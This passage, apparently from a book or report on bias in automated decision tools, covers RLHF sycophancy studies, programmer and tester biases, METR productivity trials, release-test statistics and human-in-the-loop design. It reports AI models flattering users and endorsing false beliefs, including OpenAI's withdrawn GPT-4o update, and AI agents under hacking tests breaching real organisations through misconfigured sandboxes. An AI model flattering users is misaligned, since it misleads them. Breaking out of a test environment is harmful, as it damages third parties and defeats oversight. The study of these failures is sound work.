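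The mathematics assumes unlimited ratings and perfect training, neither of which exists. The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score whenever an answer endorses a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.41 would return agreement to 30%. But the training software must first detect agreement, which may be implicit or conveyed by omission, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

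### What raters prefer

Before this analysis, Sharma and colleagues had found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for how truthful it was. More recent experiments have produced mixed results on how general this preference is.

The strongest evidence for it comes from personal advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from an online forum. Each post described a personal dispute in which forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the writer they were not in the wrong in 51% of cases.

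Two preregistered experiments followed. In one, 804 participants read an invented dispute and then an AI's reply that either took the user's side or did not. In the other, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set to be flattering or not. In both, people rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. The flattered participants also felt more in the right and were less willing to repair the relationship, with willingness 10% lower in the live chats.

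A designer who trained a model on those quality ratings would teach it to flatter, and OpenAI withdrew a model in 2025 because it flattered users too much. However, Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on their participants' ratings, and each participant saw only one kind of reply, whereas an RLHF rater usually compares two replies.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare two answers. The researchers rewrote ordinary answers to be longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The judges chose the flattering version only about half the time.

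The two results may be compatible. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated replies about their own conduct, or conduct they were asked to imagine as their own. The raters in the other study read compliments addressed to somebody else, some of them very effusive. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings favour agreement more when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person believes the mistake it contains. Nobody has tested this directly. If it is true, the approval clicks users give during their own conversations are worse training data than ratings from independent raters.

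Reward models also amplify weak human preferences for other features. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the data behind several widely used reward models. When only one of two answers had a structured format, such as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time, barely more than chance. Yet the reward models trained on these data ranked the answers differently from the majority of human judges in more than half of the test pairs for jargon, and in more than half of those for vagueness. Their rankings matched people's much more closely for lists, which people did prefer.

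One possible response is to replace the human raters with a language model, and Shapira and colleagues regard their analysis as support for feedback from sources other than people. The experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues gives reason for caution, because three commercial language models from 2024 and 2025, acting as judges, chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, well above the human rate. Extra training on pairs that marked the exaggerated answer as worse helped the reward models somewhat, reducing their disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%.

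### Whether the programmer's prejudice matters

People who worry about biased tools often suspect that the bias comes from the programmers, most of whom are men from a few ethnic groups. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, tested this suspicion with about 400 machine-learning engineers. Most were attending a university bootcamp, where the task was a graded assignment, and the rest were freelancers. Each wrote a program to predict people's maths test scores from the kind of information found on a job application, and applied it to 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers knew. The researchers also ran the programs on pairs of applicants who differed only in gender.

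The engineers received one of four packages at random. In their preregistration for *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) describe the skewed data as a convenience sample of people who fitted stereotypes about who is good at maths, which biased the data against women.

| What the engineers received | What happened |
|---|---|
| Skewed data | Comparison group |
| Representative data | Less biased predictions |
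| Skewed data and a reminder that data may be biased | More accurate predictions, mostly through less random variation |
| Skewed data, the reminder and a short guide to correcting skewed samples | Less bias from engineers who understood the guide, but most did not follow it and did worse than those with the reminder alone |

Most of the bias came from the data, but about a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working longer and responding more to incentives when they had it. For students, the incentives were a pass mark and an amount of extra credit, both randomly assigned. An extra hour of work plausibly helps more when the data are good, which suggests that an office should fix its data before it offers a bonus for accuracy.

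The reminder reduced random error but did little to reduce bias. An office that tracked only overall accuracy would mistake the improvement for a reduction in bias.

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or engineers with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased code. But the errors of two male programmers were more likely to coincide than those of a man and a woman. Averaging the predictions of a mixed pair therefore improved accuracy, even though neither was less biased than the other.

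Finding no difference is weak evidence that programmers' attitudes never matter. Only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, so the experiment had little chance of detecting anything about them. The bootcamp participants averaged 1.2 years of work experience. More importantly, the researchers had already chosen the target and the data, the decisions that a designer's assumptions can influence most. They also decided how skewed the skewed data would be, and better data would have helped less if the skew had been milder. The result does show that hiring differently, or screening programmers for prejudice, does not replace examining the data.

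### Programming with a language model

Programmers increasingly ask language models to write code, so their habits of thought now also affect how they use these models. For *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched seven students and seven professionals each work for an hour on their own projects. The programmers thought aloud while the researchers recorded their screens, then explained their choices in an interview.

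The researchers split the recordings into 2,013 actions, each a distinct step towards one goal, such as editing a line, running the program or writing a prompt. They worked with a cognitive psychologist to narrow a list of 239 named biases to 90 relevant ones and sort these into 15 categories. They then judged which categories, if any, applied to each action, and settled disagreements by discussion. They also marked every action that the programmer later undid, redid or threw away.

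By this count, 48.8% of all actions involved a bias. The share was 56.4% for the 808 actions that involved a language model, and about 44% for the others. The most frequent category in the language-model actions was instant gratification, which means accepting whatever works now even if it causes trouble later. The second most frequent was preferring a suggestion because a machine made it. One programmer who did not want to deal with web-page code pasted in a model's complete solution without reading it. When it failed, he tried another model and kept pasting solutions for seven minutes until one ran.

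| Bias in actions involving a language model | Actions | Later reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Instant gratification | 156 | 29.5% |
| Preferring the machine's suggestion | 102 | about 22% |
| Confirming a prior belief | 77 | 33.8% |
| Fixation on an initial assumption | 76 | 43.4% |
| Preferring one's own work or judgement | 31 | 38.7% |

Fixation led to the highest share of reversed work. In one session, a programmer got an error while reading a file. She blamed the environment and repeatedly ran copies of the same code before noticing that the file path was wrong.

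The figure of 48.8% deserves some scepticism. The categories are broad enough to include thanking a chatbot, which counts as treating it like a person, and the researchers had to infer what programmers were thinking. Actions with a language model also differ in kind from other actions, so the higher share does not prove that the model caused the bias. The bias label also did not predict wasted work very well. Programmers reversed 29.8% of their biased actions involving a language model, against 29.5% of all such actions, biased or not.

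Programmers reverse only the mistakes they notice, so a low reversal rate doesn't show that the code is correct. Reversals were comparatively rare among programmers who accepted a suggestion because a machine had made it. The suggestions may have been good, or these programmers may have missed faults within the hour because they didn't read the code. The researchers did not check whether the surviving code was correct, so the study cannot distinguish these explanations. In a benefits tool, undetected faults would do much more harm than an hour of visible backtracking.

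AI advice can also reflect a programmer's own bias. In *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering*, Sovrano, Dominici and Bacchelli (2026) used pairs of software dilemmas with the same logic but different wording. One version was neutral, and the other contained a hint such as an earlier success. Depending on the type of bias, the hint changed a model's choice in 5.9% to 35.3% of cases. A manager who writes that income averaging "worked well last time" and asks whether to use it again may therefore receive arguments for the opinion she already held.

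Telling the models to avoid cognitive bias, or to reason step by step, produced no statistically significant improvement for any single type of bias. Having them first state the relevant principles of good software practice cut the hints' effect by about half on average. Sovrano and colleagues tested only small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones may behave differently. In the benefits office, the equivalent prompt would start with the legal rule that entitlement depends on income in each fortnight, and would leave out what worked last time.

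## Testing the tool before release

Programmers fix only the faults they notice, so an organisation has to look for the rest before using its tool on real cases. Testers run the tool on cases with known answers and compare its results with those answers. The testers are often the people who built the tool or paid for it. They usually choose the cases too, and a test can reveal a fault only if one of those cases triggers it.

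### Tests that builders expect to pass

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and neglect evidence against it. In the classic demonstration, from *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule and asked them to discover it. Each student wrote down further sets of three numbers, with a reason for each choice, and learned whether each one followed the rule. They were to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

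The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". A student who suspects "numbers that go up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and hear yes both times. Sets like these can't expose the mistake, because any three numbers that go up by two are also in increasing order. To find it, the student has to try a set that breaks the suspected rule, such as 1, 5, 20, which also gets a yes.

Only six students got the rule right at their first announcement. They had tried eight sets on average, and nearly twice as many contradicted their stated reasons as fitted them. The 22 students whose first announcement was wrong had tried fewer than four sets on average, and about four times as many fitted their reasons as did not. After Wason told students that a rule was wrong, the next set they tried still fitted that rule in just over half the cases.

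But picking cases that fit one's idea is often sensible. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) calls this a positive test strategy when the idea is still being tested, and reserves "confirmation bias" for beliefs people already hold. If a tester enters an ordinary claim that the tool should handle and it pays the wrong amount, the test has found a real fault. The strategy misses faults that appear only in cases the tester didn't think of.

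Software testers behave much like Wason's students. *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) describes two experiments in which testers of varying expertise tended to test only what the specification described. *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals* (Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues, 2005), a review of research from the early 1990s, reports a ratio of about four to one between tests designed to show that a program works and tests that challenge it.

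Suppose that, under the benefits tool's specification, entitlement depends on income in the fortnight. In a confirming test, the tester enters an income of 400 and checks the payment. Challenging tests would include a claimant with two employers whose names are almost the same, wages that arrive a fortnight late, or a negative income because an employer has taken back an overpayment.

*Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing* (Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman, 1994) reports that the bias appeared in every condition, though it was weaker among more expert testers and those with a more complete specification. When testers in a second study thought aloud, their ideas about what to test came largely from the specification. A fuller specification probably helps because it includes more of the awkward cases, but its writer may have the same blind spots as the tester.

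These experiments are thirty years old, but researchers still study confirmation bias in similar terms. In *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, Salman, Turhan and colleagues measure it by comparing the number of tests that follow the specification with the number that go beyond it. Using a language model to design the tests doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *A Vision for Debiasing Confirmation Bias in Software Testing via LLM* reports preliminary evidence of the same bias in tests designed by ChatGPT-4.0. Newer models may do better, and an office can easily check by counting how many of the model's tests concern something the specification leaves out.

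A ratio of four to one does not by itself prove that people are testing badly, because most claims are ordinary and an office needs to know that the tool gets them right. The best ratio depends on where the faults are, which the tester doesn't know. But *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a review of earlier research, links confirmation bias in testing to more defects in released software.

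### Judging one's own work

People who test their own tool also have to decide when they have tested enough, and they may judge this badly. *Study Finds Developers Misjudge Which Testing Techniques Actually Work* compared three techniques and found that half the participants were wrong about which was most effective, a mistake estimated to reduce effectiveness by 25 to 31 percentage points. The participants did not favour any one technique, so their mistakes were closer to random error than to bias.

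Errors about the value of AI help do lean one way, at least in the one experiment that has compared developers' impressions with measured times. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, worked for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They recruited 16 experienced programmers who maintained large public software projects, and paid them $150 an hour to do tasks they had planned to do anyway. The procedure for each task was as follows:

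1. The developer described the task and forecast how long it would take with AI and without it.
2. A simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI.
3. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, and reported the time it took.

The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and the Claude models of early 2025. After the study, they estimated how much AI had changed their working time. Experts in economics and machine learning also forecast the result. The table applies each estimate to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

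| Estimate | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

Developers thought AI had saved them a fifth of their time, but tasks had taken almost a fifth longer with it. Yet they were fairly good at predicting how long tasks would take. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. They were probably better at predicting task times than at judging AI's effect because they find out how long each task took, but never see how long the same task would have taken with AI instead of without it, or the reverse.

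Becker and colleagues found signs that three factors contributed to the slowdown. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The AI's output was also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The researchers warned against applying the result to smaller or unfamiliar projects, or to later AI systems.

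That warning was justified. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second experiment, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers who had taken part in the first study took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

Both intervals are consistent with no effect, but the true saving was probably larger than estimated. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore missed much of the work on which people expected AI to help most. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. METR now thinks a speedup is likely but considers its data very weak evidence of how large it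 is.

The finding about self-assessment has held up better, although it is based on 16 people. A developer who always claimed a 20% time saving would have been badly wrong in early 2025 and might have been about right by the end of the year, without having become a better judge. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents' median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times.

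METR doubts that the gains were as large as respondents reported. It examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier experiment. Enthusiasts may be overrepresented, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

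When a manager asks the builders whether the benefits tool saves time or is ready for release, the manager is asking for the kind of judgement that failed in the first experiment. The builders' opinion is a reason to run a test, but the office should base its decision on the test result.

### The user the builder has in mind

Test designers also have to imagine the people who will use the tool, and it is easy to imagine someone who reads every instruction and notices when something is wrong. Robodebt's planners assumed that people would still have payslips from years before.

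For the doctoral dissertation *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine people who build or oversee AI systems. The dissertation attributes bias partly to design assumptions that exclude some people and partly to organisational pressure for speed and efficiency. The interviewees also said that ethical standards were weakly enforced and thought that technical corrections alone could not make a system fair. Nine interviews can illustrate how such problems look to people who work on these systems, but they can't show how common the problems are or how much harm they do.

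In aviation, the builders imagined a pilot as the user. The Boeing 737 MAX had software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, the software relied on a single faulty sensor and repeatedly forced the nose down, according to an opinion column in The Washington Times (2025).

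Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted nose-down movement and correct it within seconds. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board criticised how Boeing had tested this assumption. In the simulator, test pilots experienced the movement but not the faulty sensor reading that could cause it, so they did not face the other effects of a bad reading. These included a violently shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. The crews in the accidents faced several of these effects at once, and did not react as Boeing had assumed.

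Boeing also had evidence against the assumption in official guidance that pilots would respond within four seconds. The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that one of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

A benefits office would make the same mistake if it tested its caseworkers on one wrong recommendation at a time, in a quiet room, and assumed they would do as well with a full day's claims and a ringing phone.

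### Good metrics and uneasy testers

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually open account of how the update passed its tests.

The company ran automated evaluations of the model's abilities and behaviour, and most of the results were good. It also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. The users with the update seemed to like it. But some experienced staff who spent time talking to the model disliked the change in tone and style, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had discussed the risk of flattery before, but none of the release evaluations measured it,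 and the staff did not name it as the problem.

OpenAI weighed favourable numbers against a vague complaint and released the model. The rollout began on 24 April and was complete the next day. By Sunday 27 April the company had seen that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

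The trial with users was a poor check on this fault. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training signals, and such approval can teach a model to flatter. The trial then measured success partly by the same kind of click, so a model that had learned to flatter would do well on that measure. The staff who gave their impressions were checking instead whether the model behaved as the company's guidelines required.

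Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the metrics over its testers. This is hard to dispute in hindsight, but the company does not report how often its testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be harmless. If they felt uneasy before every release, their complaint carried little information, and a rule that any unease blocks a release would block them all. A more practical rule would require the company to look for the cause of the unease. After a few hours of reading conversations about personal problems, the testers might have been able to say what they disliked.

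OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also announced evaluations for sycophancy and, for some releases, an extra trial with volunteers.

### Tests that reached real organisations

Developers can lose control of a tool during the test itself. In 2026 AI companies were testing how well their models could break into computer systems, in environments meant to keep the models away from real targets. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported.

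OpenAI had a similar failure that month, when agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By OpenAI's account, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible.

The people running these tests relied on the test environment being cut off from outside networks, but it was not. Before any such test, someone who did not build the environment should try to reach an outside address from within it, and someone should watch the outgoing traffic while the test runs. More ordinary tools need similar checks. A benefits office that tests on copies of real claims should confirm that the test version can't send letters or stop payments.

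### What a clean run of tests proves

Suppose a tool fails on a share *p* of all cases, and testers try it on *n* cases drawn at random. The chance that they see no failure is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a tool's true failure rate is 1%, the chance that it passes 300 tests without a failure is 0.99^300, or about 0.049. If the rate were 1% or more, a clean run of 300 would happen less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call 1% the upper bound at 95% confidence. For a clean run of *n* tests, the exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), and 3/*n* is a good approximation when *n* is large.

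| Random tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong decisions this allows in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 295 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 99 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |

The bound's main limit is that it applies only to the population from which the testers drew their cases, so it holds for future cases only if they resemble the sampled ones. It also assumes that the testers know the right answers. It does not mean that the failure rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%, because that chance also depends on how good such tools usually are.

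In the benefits office, the tool is always right about the 8,500 steady earners and misjudges 20% of the 1,500 irregular earners. Suppose the testers choose 300 steady earners, whose claims are the easiest to check. The tool gets all 300 right. This suggests that its error rate for steady earners is at most about 1%. Testing 3,000 more steady earners would lower that limit, but the testers would still have no measure of the error rate for irregular earners.

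If the testers had drawn 300 claims at random from all 10,000, they would have expected about 45 from irregular earners and nine wrong decisions. The chance of finding no wrong decisions would have been about one in 9,300. If they had thought of irregular earners, testing 14 claims from that group would have given them a 96% chance of finding at least one error.

Random sampling works less well for small groups. Suppose instead that the tool misjudged only seasonal fruit pickers, who made 100 of the 10,000 claims, and that it got 20% of those wrong. A random sample of 300 claims would contain none of these errors about 55% of the time. Somebody has to know that fruit pickers exist and that their income is unusual to find this fault reliably.

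### Four steps before release

The office can turn this into a procedure:

1. Fix the release criteria before anyone sees the results, including which groups to test and how many errors to allow.
2. Ask people outside the design team to choose some of the cases.
3. Imagine that the tool has failed, and turn the explanations into further tests.
4. Test the tool together with the people who will review its recommendations.

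**Release criteria.** Suppose the office wants to rule out an error rate of 5% or more among irregular earners. All three criteria in the table do this at about 95% confidence, but they differ in how often a good tool fails them.

| Irregular earners tested | Errors allowed | Chance that a tool with 5% errors passes | Chance that a tool with 1% errors passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 5% | 55% |
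| 93 | 1 | 5% | 76% |
| 181 | 4 | 5% | 96% |

The present tool, with its 20% error rate, would almost certainly fail all of these tests. The smallest test takes little work, but it would also reject a tool with 1% errors nearly half the time. Managers whose good tool fails this way will be tempted to test it again. If they make up to ten attempts, each with a fresh sample, a tool with 5% errors has about a 40% chance of passing at least once. The criteria should therefore also state how many attempts are allowed.

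This argument rests on arithmetic, and there is little direct evidence that organisations which fix their criteria in advance release better tools. Experiments use the same precaution. Becker and colleagues, for example, had developers define their tasks before the coin flip so that AI could not change what counted as a task. But OpenAI could not have set a threshold for flattery while it had no measure of it, so organisations should also name someone in their criteria who can delay a release to investigate a complaint that fits no category.

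**Cases from outsiders.** Welfare advisers would be a good choice to supply test cases for the benefits office, because they work with people whose claims have gone wrong. The evidence for using outsiders is indirect and does not show that they find more faults. Expertise in testing reduces confirmation bias only partly, and in the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, a man and a woman made less similar programming errors than two men did.

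Outsiders will also pick unusually difficult claims, so a tool that fails on a third of those may still have a low error rate overall. The office should use their cases to find faults, and a random sample from each group to estimate how common they are.

In a **premortem**, an exercise popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, a team imagines that its project has already failed and each member writes down why. The benefits office might imagine a newspaper reporting, a year after release, that the office has demanded money from thousands of people who owed nothing. A team member might write that the tool spread a summer's wages over the whole year, and a tester can check for this error the same afternoon.

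The exercise makes criticism part of the task, so nobody has to volunteer it. Related research supports the idea. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* reports that instructions to look for evidence both for and against a hypothesis reduced a closely related bias from 50% to 27.5%. The review also cites studies in which people showed less confirmation bias when they worked more slowly and delayed their final judgement. But participants in such studies were not deciding whether to release software, and a team may still fail to imagine people it has never met.

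Estimating how many errors will reach claimants requires testing the tool together with the caseworkers who review its recommendations. Suppose a manager assumes that caseworkers will correct 80% of the tool's 300 wrong recommendations a month, which would leave 60, but they actually correct only 30%, which leaves 210. They also change 1% of the 9,700 right recommendations to wrong decisions, which adds 97. The total is 307 wrong decisions, seven more than there would be without any review.

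The office can measure this before release by adapting METR's design. It takes old claims with known answers and assigns them at random to caseworkers with or without the tool. It then compares errors and time taken, separately for steady and irregular earners. Caseworkers should handle a normal number of claims with the usual interruptions, conditions that Boeing's simulator tests left out.

This step has the best support of the four. METR's first trial found that AI models slowed developers down, even though the models had done well on tests without a human user, and the doctors who reviewed the health-cost tool's selections corrected little of its bias. Even so, the results of a short trial will probably be too favourable. Caseworkers are likely to check more carefully when they know they are in a trial, and months of correct recommendations have not yet made them careless. The office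 will therefore have to keep measuring after release, for example by placing known errors among real claims.

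## Dividing decisions between people and the tool

An operator can let the tool decide a case alone, have it recommend a decision to a person, or leave the case to a person altogether. The operator can choose differently for different cases, and usually has to because staff time is limited. Suppose the benefits office has 1,000 hours of caseworkers' time a month. If caseworkers review all 10,000 claims, they have six minutes for each, enough to read the tool's recommendation and glance at a payslip. Reviewing only the 1,500 claims from irregular earners would give them 40 minutes per claim, enough to work out someone's income fortnight by fortnight.

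Whether it is safer to have a person approve every decision depends on what that person can change and whether their changes are improvements.

### What the person can change

"Human in the loop" is the usual name for any arrangement in which a person takes part in a tool's decisions. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, sort these arrangements with an idea from computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can compute. They picture a program that pauses to put questions to a person. A question is "real" only if different answers can lead to different results. The power to stop the program doesn't count, because stopping it produces no result. This gives three types of involvement:

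- **Trivial monitoring:** the program asks no real questions, and the person can only let it run or stop it.
- **Endpoint action:** the program asks one real question at the end, and the person's answer is the result.
- **Involved interaction:** the program and the person pass the case back and forth, with several real questions and possibly no fixed limit.

If a route planner offers a driver one route to accept or reject, the driver is doing trivial monitoring. If it offers several routes to choose from, the driver performs an endpoint action. In an involved interaction, the driver also helps decide the destination, departure time and stops.

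By this definition, a caseworker who can only approve a recommendation or send it back is a monitor, even if her job title is "decision-maker". She performs an endpoint action if she can enter a different amount. But formal power to change the outcome may not be enough. In a case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA, a person formally made the final decision, yet the courts treated the arrangement as an automated decision, which EU data protection law restricts.

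A fatal crash in March 2018 shows how little a person monitoring a tool may be able to do. A self-driving Uber test car hit a pedestrian who was crossing the road. The employee at the wheel could brake or steer, but had had nothing to do for the 19 minutes the car had been driving itself. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds because nobody had programmed it to recognise jaywalkers. Its warning came 0.2 seconds before impact, which was too late to help because human reaction time is about that long. The employee had been looking down for six seconds and might have seen the pedestrian by watching the road. Criminal and civil liability fell on the employee, not the company.

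Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction where possible. When the program asks questions along the way, the person learns something about how it is reaching its result and can add facts it lacks. The questions also make large choices manageable, because a person can answer 20 yes-or-no questions but can't pick from a list of the million or so results to which the answers could lead. However, involved interaction makes it harder to tell whose input caused a mistake.

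This case for involvement rests on a formal model, a few accidents and consultations with start-ups. The researchers did not measure whether people who work on a case throughout make fewer errors. Involvement also takes the most time, so an office with six minutes per claim can't offer it to everyone.

### A weak tool, a split decision or a better tool

People stop checking a tool that is mostly right, so human-factors researchers recommend using a tool that is visibly weak, dividing the decision between people and the tool, or using a tool that is clearly better than people.

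Some invented figures show when their reasoning holds. Suppose a weak tool would get 1,000 of the office's 10,000 claims wrong, and its frequent mistakes would keep caseworkers alert enough to correct 80% of them, leaving 200 wrong decisions. The office's present tool gets only 300 claims wrong, but if caseworkers corrected 30% of those, 210 would remain, slightly more than with the weak tool. If they corrected 60%, only 120 would remain. If a later version got 20 claims wrong, the office could do without review. So the most dangerous level of reliability depends on how quickly checking declines as the tool improves, which an operator has to measure.

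A visibly weak tool can still be useful if it draws on information that people lack. A parole board can't read thousands of old cases, so even a rough forecast based on them may add something to the board's own judgement. But tools improve, and if the forecasts become more accurate each year, the board may gradually stop questioning them without deciding to.

Splitting a decision between people and a tool works only if nobody has to watch the tool's part. People tend to check a trusted machine less when they have other tasks, so giving them interesting work elsewhere can make their supervision worse. The tool should therefore take only the parts it handles almost perfectly, and people should leave those parts to it.

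New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which insures everyone in the country against injury, planned a split of this kind in 2018. It processed about two million claims a year and accepted about 96% of them. The new process was to work as follows:

1. Software checks that the claim form is complete.
2. It searches the description for words that match a known type of accident.
3. A statistical model, based on 12 million past claims, estimates the probability that the corporation should accept the claim. The software accepts claims with high scores.
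4. A second model rates the complexity of the remaining claims. The software accepts the simple ones and passes the complex ones to staff.

Incomplete forms and unrecognised accidents also go to staff. The software can't decline a claim, so its mistakes may cost the scheme money but can't deprive an injured person of cover.

The benefits office could copy this by letting its tool pay straightforward claims in full and sending every refusal, reduction or debt to a caseworker. Under this rule, Robodebt could not have issued a demand without a person's decision. But if the caseworker receives a claim already marked "refuse", she is again reviewing a recommendation. The office would do better to send her the claim and the evidence without the tool's answer.

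**Waiting for a better tool** makes sense only if the operator can tell when the tool has become good enough. To do that, the operator needs to compare the tool's performance on each group of cases with that of the people who would otherwise decide them.

### Estimating when people improve on the tool

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of earlier experiments, on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to reduce accuracy when the AI was better than people and to improve it when people were better.

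An operator who knows only this average still has to decide which cases to give to people and which to the tool. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) describes a method for yes-or-no decisions. The tool must give a calibrated probability *x* that the answer is yes. For example, the answer must be yes in 80% of all cases with *x* = 0.8. If the tool decides alone and picks the more likely answer, it is right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*).

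*V*(*x*) is the chance that a person who sees the score *x* decides correctly. The operator can estimate it from a trial in which people see the score on every case, then apply two rules:

- Let the tool decide where max(*x*, 1 − *x*) is greater than *V*(*x*), and leave the other cases to a person.
- If the graph of *V* curves upwards, show the person the exact score on those cases.

The second rule follows from averaging. In the researchers' experiment, people who saw a score of 0.24 were right about 73% of the time, and those who saw 0.81 were right about 79% of the time, which averages to 76% if there are equal numbers of each. If the tool had shown the average score, about 0.53, for both kinds of case, people would have been right only about 63% of the time.

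A perfectly rational person would never do worse than the tool, because she could always copy its answer. If everyone were perfectly rational, accuracy alone would never justify automating a decision under the first rule. Automation raises accuracy only because real people use the score poorly.

The method assumes that a person's accuracy depends on the score, not on its wording or which other cases the tool has kept. This is unlikely to be exactly true, so Agarwal and colleagues tested their predictions. In July 2024, 1,501 online participants each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They saw a probability from GPT-4o, a leading language model at the time, which had no internet access. Participants could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance at $20 that rose with their accuracy.

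The estimated *V*(*x*) was lower than the AI's own accuracy whenever the score was below 0.33 or above 0.69. The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide statements with those scores and give people the uncertain ones in between. In September 2024 the researchers tried five policies on 2,000 new participants. The table also shows the AI's accuracy on its own.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
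| People, without the AI's score | 68.9% |
| People, with the score | 72.3% |
| People, with one of three rough scores | 72.5% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI if confident, otherwise people without the score | 74.7% |
| The AI if confident, otherwise people with the score | 74.9% |

The first-stage predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results for all five policies. The largest error was for people without the score, who did better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also a little easier for people.

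The best split beat the AI alone by 1.6 points. Showing people the score on the uncertain statements added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. Almost all of the gain came from the AI and people dividing the statements rather than working on the same ones. This is some evidence against the preference for involved interaction, but participants saw only a number and couldn't ask the AI for its reasons or give it information it lacked.

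### People who check less and still overrule

Participants put in less effort when the AI was most confident, spending about 40% less time on statements it scored at 1 than on those it scored at 0.5. But they still followed its confident answers too little, and would have been right more often if they had simply copied them. If reliable tools make people complacent, participants should have followed these answers too readily.

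The main reason was participants' overconfidence in their own information. In the first stage, 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that removing this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, whereas correcting people's undue distrust of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1 points.

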